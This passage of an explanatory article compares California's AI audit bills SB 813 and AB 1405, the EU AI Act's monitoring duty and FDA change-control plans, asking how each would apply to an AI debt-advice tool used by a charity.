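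Earlier versions of SB 813 went further. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises one under which courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its AI. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Another version, described in California State Assembly's *SB 813*, called for standards that covered "efficacy" and "reliability" as well as safety, which would have come closer to Ana's question. The final law doesn't mention efficacy.

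The second bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct the audits the bill covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors that break the rules, which could cost them more than a fine. SB 813 defines these audits as checks on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a company could pass even if its AI gave poor debt advice.

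The EU's AI Act includes a duty that resembles the charity's monitoring. The Act's *Chapter IX* requires providers to collect and review experience from the use of their systems, so that they can see when something needs immediate correction. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III. The monitoring duty is in Chapter IX, but the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation that Chapter III requires, so it is unclear whether the new dates apply to monitoring.

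The Act may not help Ana much in either case. The National Law Review (2026) lists credit assessment among the Act's high-risk uses. That probably covers a system that decides whether she gets a loan, but not one that advises her whether to take it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to asking whether a system helps people, because it reviews medical devices for effectiveness as well as safety. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get advance approval for changes to a medical AI. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. In the 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA says its recommendations aren't binding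 and asks for methods that keep the device safe and effective for all the patient groups it is meant for.

A device can be effective in this sense without helping a particular patient act on her own reasons better than she would alone. Debt advice is also outside the FDA's remit, but the charity could write a similar plan into its contract with the developer. Under that plan, the charity might only have to rerun its old cases after a correction to a table of court fees. A new model would have to run silently alongside the advisers again before any client saw its advice.
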